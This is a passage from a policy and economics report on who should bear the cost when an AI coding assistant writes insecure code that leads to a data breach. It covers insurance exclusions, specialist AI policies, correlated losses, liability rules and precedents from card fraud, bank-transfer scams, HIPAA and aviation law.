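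The words "any person" could extend the exclusion beyond the firm's use of the assistant. If the thief used a chatbot to write the script that copied the records, the insurer could argue that the claim arises from the *thief's* use of AI, even if the firm's founders had written every line of the app themselves. Other insurers use narrower wording. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote one exclusion that applies to anything "in any way involving" generative AI, but only when the insured company uses it.

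No court seems to have decided whether a breach arises out of AI when an assistant writes the flaw and a person exploits it. The insurer has the simpler argument, which is that the theft would not have happened without the assistant's bad rule. Courts in many states require only a loose causal link for "arising out of". Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, an insurance broker's note to clients, warns that the ISO exclusion may apply even when AI is only one of several contributing factors.

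The firm can reply that the ISO exclusion defines generative AI as the system or model and doesn't mention its output. It can also argue that no AI was running by the time of the theft, and that the database was enforcing an ordinary access rule. Courts also tend to read exclusions narrowly and resolve real ambiguity against the insurer that wrote them.

The firm could also argue that its own failure to test the app was a separate cause. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man had filed down the trigger of his pistol and took it along while driving off-road to hunt rabbits. When the car hit a bump, the gun went off and paralyzed a passenger. His homeowner's policy excluded injuries arising out of the use of a car, but California's supreme court made the insurer pay because he had been careless with the gun, apart from his driving. The clinic firm's argument is weaker because failing to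 test an access rule causes harm only if the rule is wrong, and this rule was wrong because of the assistant. A filed-down trigger is dangerous even without a car.

Under wording as broad as Berkley's, the firm would probably lose a coverage dispute, but under the ISO wording it would have a real case. The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so here it would have to prove that AI wrote the rule. The best proof is the saved conversation with the assistant, which is also the firm's best evidence against the vendor. A firm that keeps the conversation to sue the vendor may therefore give its own insurer grounds to deny the claim.

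Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects a new generation of disputes over such wording and compares it to "silent cyber" about 20 years ago, when standard policies were paying for hacking losses that insurers had not priced in. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and then built a large market in separate cyber policies.

### Do the specialist AI policies cover bad code?

On paper, a few insurance products pay for breaches caused by AI-generated software. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, add-ons and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, using language models to find sources and check consistency, and then settled disagreements by discussion.

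| Code | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Covered by name or by broad wording | 243 |
| Silent or unclear | 127 |
| Excluded | 91 |
| No public position, or not relevant | 969 |

The threat closest to the clinic's is "Insecure AI-Generated Code". The coders counted it as covered by Armilla's and AIUC's liability policies, Coalition's AI add-on to its cyber policy, and Vouch's insurance for tech startups. They coded Testudo's policy as silent on it.

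This evidence is weaker than it looks because the coders relied largely on public marketing and filings, and counted a threat as covered if a product page named it or used a broad phrase such as "AI Model Error". Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the result is an upper limit on the cover insurers claim to offer and can't predict which claims they will pay. Hinton, for example, describes Coalition's add-on as covering AI-related security failures and fraudulent transfer instructions, which is narrower than covering faulty AI output in general.

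It's also unclear whether these products are meant for the clinic firm. Much of the specialist market is aimed at companies whose product contains AI, such as a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong answer. The clinic's booking app was written by an AI but doesn't contain any, so a policy that pays when "the insured's AI system" fails might not cover a breach. Such a policy would suit a vendor better. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover and Armilla up to $25 million, enough for quite a few clinic breaches if courts ever made vendors liable for them.

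The threats insurers cover don't seem to match the harm very closely. A companion study matched the same 55 threats with 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model slowly gets worse as the world changes, but none of the incidents involved it. Three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

### Do insurers make their customers more secure?

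Insurers have a good financial reason to insist on security testing. If the clinic app has a 1% chance each year of a breach that uses up the policy's $1 million limit, the insurer expects to pay an average of $10,000 a year. A $10,000 penetration test that halved the risk would pay for itself in two years.

Romanosky and three colleagues read the policies and pricing rules that cyber insurers had filed with state regulators. They reported in 2019 that a company's size affected its premium more than any particular security control did. RUSI, a British research institute, concluded in a 2021 study that cyber insurance had improved security less than policymakers hoped.

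Then ransomware made the policies expensive. According to the broker Marsh, US cyber insurance prices more than doubled in the year to the end of 2021, and many insurers began to refuse companies that lacked multi-factor authentication. Some insurers enforced this requirement in court. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics company that had said it used multi-factor authentication for administrators' accounts but, according to Travelers, mostly didn't. The company, which had already been hit by ransomware, agreed to the cancellation within weeks.

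Some evidence suggests that insurers ask about the right things. In a study published in 2023, Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to its security questionnaire with their later claims. Companies that systematically hardened their systems, for instance by turning off features they didn't need, were less than a fifth as likely as others to have a cyber incident. Multi-factor authentication made a clear difference only when companies used it everywhere. These are correlations, and a company that hardens its systems is probably careful in other ways too. But they suggest that insurers could use such answers to tell good risks from bad ones, which is the first step toward charging riskier companies more.

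Competition discourages insurers from demanding tests, because they can lose customers to insurers that don't. Cyber insurance prices have fallen since 2023, which makes it harder to be strict. CSIS argues that insurers are currently "regulating by withdrawal" on AI, because they exclude the risk when they could be setting standards for it. An insurer that won't cover losses from bad AI-written code has no reason to care whether its customers test it.

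It is unclear whether any insurer asks how much of a company's code AI wrote. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers are narrowing AI cover partly through the questions on application forms, so some ask about AI in general. Reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) are at least aware of vibe coding. The Reinsurance Association of America's *Artificial Intelligence* mentions it as one of AI's benefits, because it lets people without technical skills build working applications.

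An insurer would soon learn little from asking firms whether AI wrote their code, because nearly all of them will say yes. It would learn much more by asking whether anyone has tried to open one customer's records from another customer's account. A firm could answer that honestly without knowing how to program, and it could lose its policy if it answered falsely.

Many cyber insurers also scan their customers' systems from the outside. A scan could plausibly find a flaw like Moltbook's exposed database key, but it would miss the clinic's flaw, which is visible only to someone who has signed in. To catch that, the insurer would need test accounts inside the app, which is more intrusive and more expensive.

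AIUC comes closest to making a safety standard part of the product, because it ties its insurance to an audit against AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. If vendors bought this cover, an insurer would be checking the assistant itself, which could improve thousands of apps at once. But a vendor that owes its customers at most $2,400 has little reason to buy it.

### The same flaw in thousands of apps

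Insurance works best when losses are independent, meaning that one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 small software firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects 100 claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the breaches are independent, there will almost never be more than 130 claims in a year, so the insurer can set its prices with some confidence.

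Now suppose half of those firms use the same assistant, and in one app out of ten it makes the same mistake. That is 500 apps. A thief who notices the pattern can write a script that tries it on every app the assistant has built:

10,000 × 50% × 10% = 500 claims, or $500 million at once

The Lovable vulnerability described earlier followed this pattern, with weak access rules on many different sites. Insuring customers of several vendors would help less than one might hope, because models share weaknesses. In Veracode's tests, for example, models as a group did badly on log injection.

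Leung and colleagues consider dependence on a few large models the only new problem in insuring AI. Customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case, and none of the products they studied covers losses that spread across many insured companies. They discuss remedies ranging from customers using more than one model to a government backstop like the one for terrorism insurance. Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, but those need a clear trigger, such as a hurricane reaching a certain strength, and nobody has agreed on one for a failing model.

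They mostly have sudden failures in mind, such as an update that makes a model worse overnight. Insecure code builds up more slowly. If a vendor retrains its model, the apps the model writes afterward are safer, but the apps it has already written keep their flaws until somebody fixes each one.

The danger may be smaller than calculated. The thief still has to find each app, many apps hold nothing worth stealing, and a flaw that appears in 500 apps is easier for honest researchers to notice. Cyber insurers kept selling policies after the MOVEit attack hit thousands of organizations through one flaw. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to cap what they pay for any one model provider's failure, or to exclude such events. Such an exclusion would leave the clinic firm without cover if its flaw turned out to be a common one.

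### Can the insurer sue the vendor?

After paying a claim, the insurer can seek to recover the money from the vendor in the policyholder's place, a right called subrogation. It may have paid for many breaches that trace back to the same assistant. Insurers have tried subrogation against technology suppliers, with little success so far.

Blackbaud sells fundraising software to charities and schools. After a ransomware attack on the company in 2020, many of its customers had to investigate the breach and notify their donors. Travelers and Philadelphia Indemnity paid those costs for the customers they insured and sued Blackbaud in Delaware to recover them. In 2024 a judge dismissed the suits because the insurers had combined their customers' claims without showing what each customer had lost and why Blackbaud was responsible. The insurers filed more detailed complaints, which the judge dismissed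 in 2025. They appealed, so that ruling may not be final.

The security company Trustwave had certified that Heartland, a payment processor, met the card industry's security rules. Hackers broke into Heartland in 2008 and stole more than 100 million card numbers. Heartland's insurers, Lexington and Beazley, paid $30 million and sued Trustwave ten years later to recover it. There seems to be no published judgment ordering Trustwave to pay. In a more recent suit, a Chubb company sought $500,000 from Trustwave and another contractor after a ransomware attack on CoWorx, a staffing company.

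A coding vendor would be harder to sue than Blackbaud or Trustwave. Blackbaud held the stolen data and Trustwave was responsible for checking Heartland's security, while a coding vendor only supplies the tool. The Blackbaud rulings would also make it harder for an insurer to combine hundreds of small breaches into one case, because the insurer would have to prove each customer's loss separately.

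The insurer also inherits the firm's $2,400 cap. Even if it won all 500 of the claims in the example above, it would recover:

500 × $2,400 = $1.2 million, out of $500 million paid

The clinics' insurers might do better, because the vendor's cap doesn't bind the clinics. The insurers would still have to overcome the economic loss rule, and each clinic's share of the $500,000 might not be worth a lawsuit. But the insurer of a large hospital group that bought a vibe-coded app could easily have several million dollars to recover, and an insurer is probably most likely to sue a vendor in a case like that.

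## Who can prevent these breaches most cheaply?

Vendors' liability caps leave nearly all the cost of a breach with the deployer, its customers and their insurers. That is sensible for some flaws, where the deployer can prevent a breach more cheaply than the vendor. For other flaws, the vendor could prevent breaches at a small fraction of the deployers' cost.

### When is a precaution worth its cost?

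The *Carroll Towing* formula for reasonable care comes from a barge accident. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, drifted into a tanker and sank with her cargo of flour. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had left the day before, so nobody noticed the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, ruled that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours. He reasoned that a precaution is due when

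B < PL

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident and L is the loss it would cause. Two other companies were also at fault, so the owner could recover a third of the loss from each and had to bear the last third itself.

A precaution rarely removes the whole risk, so it is useful to compare its cost with how much it reduces the expected loss. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) gives an example of an accident that causes a loss of 100.

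| | No care | Moderate care | High care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of accident | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Expected loss | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Cost of care | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Total cost | 15 | 13 | 14 |

High care prevents the most accidents, but moderate care is best because moving from moderate to high care costs 3 more and reduces expected harm by only 2. The best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm if one occurs.

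*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains why strict liability and negligence can both lead an injurer to take the level of care that minimizes the total cost of precautions and accidents. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both, so it chooses that level. Under negligence, it pays for accidents only if its care falls below the court's standard. If the court sets the standard at the cost-minimizing level, the injurer spends less by meeting it than by taking less care and paying for accidents.

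Under negligence, unlike strict liability, an injurer that takes the required care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to do the risky thing less often. A careful vendor could keep selling its app builder to people who store medical records, without counting the remaining breaches as a cost. Shavell sees the same problem with anything that courts find hard to judge, including research and development, and model training could easily be an example. A court can check whether a vendor ran a security scan, but it would struggle to decide whether the vendor should have spent another month training its model.

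### When both sides can take care

If the victim can also take care, at a cost of y, the goal is to minimize x + y + p(x,y)h. Under strict liability alone, a victim who expects full compensation has no reason to be careful. The usual solution is a defense that denies compensation to careless victims. With that defense, or under a negligence rule, both sides take the right amount of care if courts set the standards correctly.

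The clinic firm is a victim of the breach and lost $1.1 million. If the vendor always repaid those losses in full, the firm would have less reason to check, using test accounts, whether one patient can open another's record. The firm and the vendor both harmed the patients, who could have done nothing to prevent the breach.

Courts don't always know the best level of care, and a simpler approach is to put the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) traces this principle to a 1970 book by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. It splits the principle into several factors, including who can most cheaply reduce the risk, who can most cheaply cut back the risky activity and who is best able to bear the risk. In the clinic case, these factors could point to different parties. The firm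 could stop asking patients about their symptoms, but a large vendor could absorb a $2 million loss much more easily.

### The same losses, two different answers

In this invented example, a vendor's customers run 100,000 apps. Each year attackers breach 1% of them through one common flaw, such as a secret key left where any visitor can read it. The average loss is $50,000:

100,000 × 1% × $50,000 = $50 million a year, or $500 per app

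The vendor can prevent 60% of this loss for $5 million a year. Each deployer can prevent 80% of its own $500 share with a $2,000 review.

Now suppose a different flaw causes the same losses, but the correct code depends on which users should see which data in each app. The vendor would have to guess each app's rules, so spending $20 million would prevent only 5% of the losses. A deployer knows its own rules and can prevent 60% of its share of the losses with $100 of testing.

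| Who acts | Total cost | Loss prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common flaw: the vendor | $5 million | $30 million | Saves $25 million |
| Common flaw: every deployer | $200 million | $40 million | Wastes $160 million |
| App-specific flaw: the vendor | $20 million | $2.5 million | Wastes $17.5 million |
| App-specific flaw: every deployer | $10 million | $30 million | Saves $20 million |

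The vendor should fix the common flaw. Deployers could prevent more of the breaches it causes, but their reviews would cost 40 times as much as the vendor's fix. Deployers should fix the app-specific flaw. A rule that makes one side pay for every breach will therefore make the wrong side pay for some flaws.

Who can prevent a breach most cheaply depends mostly on whether the same code would be right in every app. A login page that never checks the password is always wrong, but a rule that lets every user read every row is fine for a small sales team's customer list and unacceptable for a clinic. The clinic firm's flaw falls between these cases. The vendor's assistant had enough information to identify the users as patients and infer that they shouldn't read one another's records, but not to determine whether a receptionist at one clinic may see another clinic's bookings. As models get better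 at such inferences and at testing their own work, the vendor's costs should fall, and it will become the least-cost avoider for more flaws.

A few extra words about production helped enough in Deng and colleagues' experiment to suggest that vendors may be able to prevent many real flaws cheaply. But the team sorted flaws by cause, not by the cost of preventing them, so the share that vendors could prevent cheaply is unknown.

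Expected losses also vary widely around the $500 average. Assuming the same 1% chance of a breach, the clinic app's expected loss is $20,000 a year. If the vendor removes 60% of that, $8,000 remains, and a $2,000 review that removes 80% of the remainder saves $6,400, so the vendor and the firm should both act. For a recipe site with no accounts, the review would cost more than it saves. *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security*, a 2011 model of a software monopoly, also found that differences in customers' losses were a key factor in whether liability works.

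When several parties can each reduce the risk cheaply, any of them with nothing to lose may do too little, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Jim Dempsey of Stanford has proposed something close to assigning liability by type of flaw. Livesay (2024) reports in *Stanford's Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards* that, under the proposal, regulators would set a minimum standard based on common, routinely exploited flaws, and a safe harbor would protect companies with secure development practices.

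### Why don't contracts settle this?

In theory, it might hardly matter who is liable. A vendor that had to pay for breaches would raise its price, and customers who had to pay would demand a discount for a risky tool. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a case in which making an AI model's supplier liable changes only its fees, not investment in safety. Shavell finds that if customers know a product's risks perfectly, makers have the right incentives even without liability.

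In the example above, fixing the common flaw costs the vendor $50 per app and prevents $300 of losses. Customers should be glad to pay an extra $50 for the fix, but they can't see whether the vendor has made it, since a safe app and an unsafe one look the same in use. A vendor that spends the money may just look more expensive than its competitors.

The vendor's contract makes this worse. If all 1,000 breached customers recovered the full $2,400 that the clinic firm's cap allows, the vendor would owe:

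1,000 × $2,400 = $2.4 million

Preventing 60% of those breaches would cost the vendor $5 million but save it only $1.44 million. The vendor would lose money by preventing $30 million of harm, unless its better security attracted or retained enough customers.

Patients aren't parties to the contract. When the vendor and the firm agree on a price, neither has a reason to count the patients' $400,000 loss unless one of them expects to pay it.

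Making deployers liable could still put some pressure on vendors, because customers who face lawsuits will want a safer tool. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) suggests that this pressure may work only when liability is high. In its model, doctors are liable if they rely on a tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients. At first, more liability can make doctors use AI less for those patients. The developer improves the tool's accuracy for them only once liability passes a threshold.

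### Deployers who can't pay

Liability has little effect on a firm that couldn't pay the damages anyway, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the clinic firm has $150,000 and no insurance. The expected harm from a breach is $20,000 a year, but the firm can lose only what it has:

1% × $150,000 = $1,500

A $2,000 review that removed 80% of the risk would save society $16,000 but save the firm only $1,200, so a rational firm would skip it. The firm would still run a free test with two accounts. It would also build more risky apps than it should, because other people would bear most of the harm.

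Deployers may check too little even if they can pay. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes verification as partly a public good, because each company's checking also produces tools and knowledge that help others. The company therefore pays the whole cost of checking but gets only part of the benefit.

Hay and Spier, in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, study a similar three-way problem. If users can pay for the harm they cause, making them solely liable is best, because they will then want safe products. If users are alike and have limited assets, the manufacturer should pay whatever the user can't. In the clinic case, that would be $250,000 of the patients' harm.

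That rule has drawbacks when users differ, as a vendor's customers do. Hay and Spier find that it distorts product safety if some users are richer than others, and distorts sales if the users who value the product most are more likely, or less likely, than others to cause harm. In those cases, making only users liable may be better. Another option is compulsory insurance, which LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends for certain uses of AI. It would ensure there was money for victims, but it would make apps safer only if insurers could tell which firms tested their apps.

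### What liability itself costs

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) note that it takes more than a dollar in legal expenses, on average, to get a dollar to the victim of a product accident. Suppose the vendor fixes the common flaw and then pays for the remaining $20 million of breaches under strict liability. At a dollar of legal expenses per dollar paid, those expenses would add $20 million and reduce the $25 million saving to $5 million. A negligence rule could avoid much of this cost because a careful vendor would owe nothing for those breaches, though the two sides might spend a lot arguing about whether it had been careful.

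Polinsky and Shavell conclude that product liability is often not worth its cost, especially where market forces and regulation already make products safe. Their argument is weaker for coding assistants, at least in the United States, because buyers can't see the risk and no law sets a security standard for the code.

Many victims also won't sue or won't be able to prove who wrote the flaw. If only one breach in ten led to a successful claim for the full loss, fixing the common flaw would save the vendor $3 million in damages, less than the fix costs. The textbook remedy is to multiply damages by ten, so that the vendor expects to pay for all the harm it causes.

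### A model of patches and standards

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) uses a mathematical model to compare three policies: making the vendor pay for customers' losses, making it pay customers' patching costs, and setting a government standard for investment in security. Installing a patch, an update that fixes a flaw, takes time and money, so some users don't bother, and their unpatched systems put other users at risk. A zero-day attack happens before any patch is available.

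When vendors have time to invest in better security, the best policy depends on how common zero-day attacks are.

| Policy | Zero-day attacks are rare | Zero-day attacks are common |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for losses | Can improve security and welfare | Ineffective |
| Vendor pays for patching | Paying the full cost can be best | Paying part of the cost helps if patching is cheap |
| Government standard | Can beat both kinds of liability | Worse than paying part of the cost, unless patching is expensive |

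The main problem with loss liability is that the vendor raises its price to have fewer users and therefore fewer claims. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, August's summary, treats this as a reason to avoid loss liability altogether, but the published paper finds that such liability can help when zero-day attacks are rare enough.

The flyingpenguin blog post *Who Should be Responsible for Software Security?* objects that the model treats investment in security as little more than patching, like patching a dam that the builder should have designed to withstand floods. This criticism seems overstated, since the long-run version of the model lets vendors invest in having fewer vulnerabilities to begin with.

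The model fits coding assistants only in part. In the model, users endanger one another, as when a worm spreads between computers, but the clinic's bad rule doesn't spread to other apps. The vendor also can't send every customer the same patch, because each app has its own code. And the model covers users' losses, not those of people like the patients. When a vendor raises prices to limit its liability, the model counts any drop in customers as a loss, but patients may be better off if a firm that can't secure their records never builds the app.

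Its finding about patching costs may be more useful. Attackers can easily discover a flaw in a small AI-written app before anyone has written a fix, as in a zero-day attack. Fixing the flaw may be cheap, since an assistant can often rewrite a bad rule in minutes. Under the model, it is better in those conditions for the vendor to pay part of the cost of repairs. A vendor could cover its share by scanning old apps and repairing known flaws for free.

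### A model of double-checking

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) studies a problem closer to the clinic firm's. Its economic model describes a user who relies on AI for something that could harm other people. For the clinic firm, that would be publishing the app.

Publishing an app benefits the user, but publishing a flawed one harms others more than it benefits the user, and it also damages the user's reputation. A reliable AI correctly tells the user whether publishing is safe, while an unreliable one answers at random. The user can pay to double-check the answer, which sometimes reveals that the AI was unreliable. The developer can pay to make the AI more reliable, but the user can't see whether the developer has done so.

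If the user is liable, the user double-checks exactly when checking is worthwhile. But the developer invests nothing in reliability, because it doesn't pay for the harm and can't charge more for an improvement nobody can see. If the developer is liable, it invests in reliability, but less than would be ideal, and the user often checks too little because the developer will pay.

Whether the user or the developer should be liable depends on how reliable the AI already is. The paper illustrates this with a benefit of 4, reputational damage of 4, harm of 20 and a 30% chance that the activity is harmful. A double-check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of unreliable answers. A liable user then double-checks if the AI is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. Making the developer liable becomes better at about 65%. Double-checking is still worthwhile at that level, but the developer's investment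 is worth more than the lost checks. These percentages depend on invented costs, so they don't show whether today's assistants are reliable enough for developer liability to be better.

The user's skill also matters. If the double-check cost the same but caught only 10% of unreliable answers, it would never be worthwhile in this example, and making the developer liable would be at least as good however reliable the AI was. A founder who can't program is in roughly that position when reading code, but can still catch a bad access rule by using two test accounts. The model therefore supports the conclusion of the 100,000-app example that deployers should be liable for flaws they can realistically find.

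De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the user liable unless the user double-checked, in which case the developer pays. This rule can keep users checking while still giving the developer a reason to invest. A court would need proof of the check, such as a saved record of the test with two accounts. But users could run useless checks just to shift the blame. And once the AI is good enough that users stop checking, they become liable again and the developer has no reason to improve it.

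The hidden investment and the harm to outsiders both fit coding assistants well. The assumption that someone can usefully double-check fits professional programmers much better than it fits an agent that builds and publishes an app overnight. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), for highly autonomous agents it is unclear who is responsible for vulnerabilities that no person has examined.

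The assumption that both sides can pay for all the harm fits worst. De Chiara and colleagues accept that the best rule would change if one side couldn't, and might have to include regulation before any harm occurs. They also find that if users could see how accurate the AI is, making the user liable would lead to the right investment and the right amount of checking. Publishing how often AI assistants produce insecure code, measured with the vendor's own scans switched on, would bring the market closer to that result. It wouldn't protect the clinic's patients enough, because a firm with $150,000 would still have little reason to pay for a safer assistant.

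## What happened when liability was moved in other fields?

Card networks, regulators and legislatures have repeatedly moved the cost of fraud, crashes and data breaches from one party to another, and researchers have measured some of the effects. Their findings help test the assumptions in economic models of liability about what companies do once they have to pay. None of these liability shifts involved AI-written code, and only some had a good comparison group.

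### Counterfeit cards

Until October 2015, if a thief copied the magnetic stripe on an American payment card and used the copy in a shop, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. Chip cards are much harder to copy because the chip creates a new code for each payment. But the bank had to pay for the new cards and the shop for a new terminal, and neither gained much by switching before the other did.

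According to *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025), the card networks changed their rules on October 1, 2015, so that the shop paid for fraud if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop couldn't read the chip. The bank still paid if both or neither had chip technology. For credit and ordinary debit cards, chip payments grew from under 5% of in-person payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022.

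The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) used data from the card networks to compare fraud in the year of the change with fraud a year later.

| Card fraud | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | −21% |
| Remote, mostly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | +34% |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion | +6% |

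These figures support the usual account, in which counterfeit fraud fell and thieves moved online, but the longer record for debit cards is mixed. On networks that grew out of cash machines, where customers traditionally enter a PIN, counterfeit fraud fell from 3.2 cents per $100 spent in 2015 to 1.7 cents in 2021. On Visa, Mastercard and Discover, it fell from 9.0 cents to 6.6 cents by 2017, then rose to 9.1 cents by 2021. In France and Australia, counterfeit fraud was about 0.1 cents per $100 spent.

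Part of the reason may be that American chip cards kept their magnetic stripe. Criminals copied the stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, so the terminal read the stripe instead. Visa and Mastercard also didn't require a PIN, and fraud with lost or stolen debit cards nearly tripled on their networks.

The evidence that fraud moved online is also mixed. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found no surge in the rate of online debit fraud right after the change. On the Visa-type networks, the rate rose faster in the two years before the change than in the two years after. The Federal Reserve's 2016 figures include credit cards and Hayashi's data do not, so both findings could be right.

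Nearly all shops faced the new rule on the same day (gas stations had until 2020), so there was no obvious comparison group. The rule very probably caused the rush to buy terminals, since it made shops without them pay, but its effect on total fraud is much less certain. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* reports that debit fraud losses at larger banks rose from 7.8 cents per $100 in 2011 to 17.6 cents in 2023. Cardholders' share of these losses rose from under 2% to about 22%, although the rules on what cardholders owe had not changed.

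A rule that made coding vendors liable unless they ran a security scan would probably have a similar effect. Nearly every vendor would soon run one, and attackers would look for what the scans missed.

### Scams by bank transfer

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks someone into sending money from their own account. British victims used to bear the loss unless their bank chose to repay them. Most big banks had joined a voluntary code, and in 2023 its members repaid 68% of what their customers lost, compared with 17% at other firms. The bank that held the fraudster's account generally paid nothing.

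Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to repay eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. Firms can refuse to repay customers who weren't careful enough, unless those customers were vulnerable.

The receiving bank's position is fairly close to a coding vendor's. It had no contract with the victim and could say that the victim's own bank should have stopped the payment. But it had opened the account the fraudster used and could monitor the payments going through it.

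Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, used surveys, 25 interviews and data from 23 firms that handle 95% of these payments. It compared scams in the rule's first year with those from April to December 2023, before firms began to prepare. After adjusting for the usual summer peak, it found that the value of scams had fallen by about 21%, or £73 million a year.

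Fraud fell most at the firms with the most to lose. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut them by at most 23%, and some didn't cut them at all. One firm that hadn't joined the voluntary code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls. This is decent evidence that the financial incentive mattered. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to have less extreme ones in the next anyway, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

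Whether the rule was worth its cost depends on how much fraud moved elsewhere. Losses from scams involving payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

| Yearly effect | £ million |
|---|---|
| Fall in the scams measured | +73 |
| Firms' extra costs for prevention and claims | −44 to −56 |
| Likely fall in scams that victims hadn't yet reported | +18 |
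| Rise in scams that sent money abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| Total | −4 to +8 |

Frontier Economics thinks the true total is positive because scams would probably have grown without the rule. That seems reasonable, but nobody can measure it because the rule applied to every firm at once. The study also covers only one year, and victims of investment scams can take 18 months to report them.

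Critics had worried that customers would grow careless once their banks had to repay them. The regulator reports that firms repaid 88% of eligible losses in the first 18 months, and that there was no sign that customers had become significantly less cautious (PSR, 2026). This is weak evidence because only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey had heard of the repayment rule, whereas software companies have lawyers and would soon learn that their vendor was liable.

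About 69% of these scams start on online platforms, which don't have to repay anyone under the rule. Some of the people Frontier Economics interviewed thought the rule therefore left out the companies best placed to reduce fraud.

### Suppliers that handle health data

Before 2013, a supplier such as the clinic firm (a "business associate" under HIPAA) had privacy duties mainly through its contract with the clinic. The health department, HHS, could penalize the clinic but not the supplier. In January 2013, HHS issued a rule that made suppliers and their subcontractors directly liable for HIPAA penalties. They had until September 2013 to comply.

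This should be the most useful case, because it made software suppliers answerable for breaches of the same kind of data, but there seems to be no study that isolates its effect on breaches.

Comparing the number of breaches before and after 2013 wouldn't show whether moving liability improved security, because the same rule also changed what counts as a breach. Previously, companies had to report an incident only if it posed a significant risk of harm. The current, stricter test presumes that an incident is a breach, so reported breaches could have risen even if security had improved. Ransomware also became much more common in the following years.

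A better study would compare suppliers with hospitals. Both became subject to the new reporting test at the same time, but only hospitals were already liable for penalties. If breaches at suppliers had fallen relative to those at hospitals, liability would be a plausible cause. The researcher would have to identify which breaches happened at suppliers, since hospitals sometimes report those themselves.

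Enforcement was slow and sometimes very light, so even a good study might find little effect. HHS first settled with a supplier in 2016, when Catholic Health Care Services of the Archdiocese of Philadelphia paid $650,000 over a stolen phone with data on 412 nursing home residents. A company that expected to pay as little as MMG Fusion did would have had almost no financial reason to spend more on security.

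The rule also generally does not cover a coding vendor that only supplies a tool and never handles patients' records, because such a vendor is not a business associate.

### Old aircraft

Before 1994, the owner of a small plane built in the 1950s could sue its manufacturer after a crash. That year, Congress exempted manufacturers from most product liability claims over aircraft that had fewer than 20 seats and were at least 18 years old. Most of the fleet was already older than that, so most owners immediately lost the right to bring such claims.

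In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. Their method is the best of any in these cases. A manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so if accidents suddenly become rarer once the manufacturer is no longer liable for planes that old, the likely cause is a change in how people fly and maintain them.

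The chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from a base of 0.74% a year. The authors checked this in several ways:

- They looked only at the years after 1994 and followed planes as they turned 18. The fall was again about 11%.
- They pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987. No fall appeared.
- They compared only 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes. The fall was about 15%, but it could have been chance.

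The published version put the fall at 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

Helland and Tabarrok attribute the improvement to more care by pilots and owners. Owners retired more of their old planes, and night flying dropped sharply. To study pilots' habits, they looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on weather, because those pilots should be fairly typical. After the law, pilots in such accidents were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected within the past year.

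However, the fall was in minor accidents. Serious accidents didn't change measurably, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's rough estimate of 58 fewer deaths a year. Some of the improvement also came from people flying less, which has its own downside.

The study shows that people who can't recover their losses sometimes take more care, which is a reason to keep some liability on professional software teams. It doesn't show that protecting coding vendors from liability would make software safer. A pilot who skips an inspection risks dying, while a founder who skips a security test mostly risks other people's records. The study also doesn't measure how manufacturers behave, since it deliberately looked at products they could no longer change, whereas a coding vendor can change its product every week.

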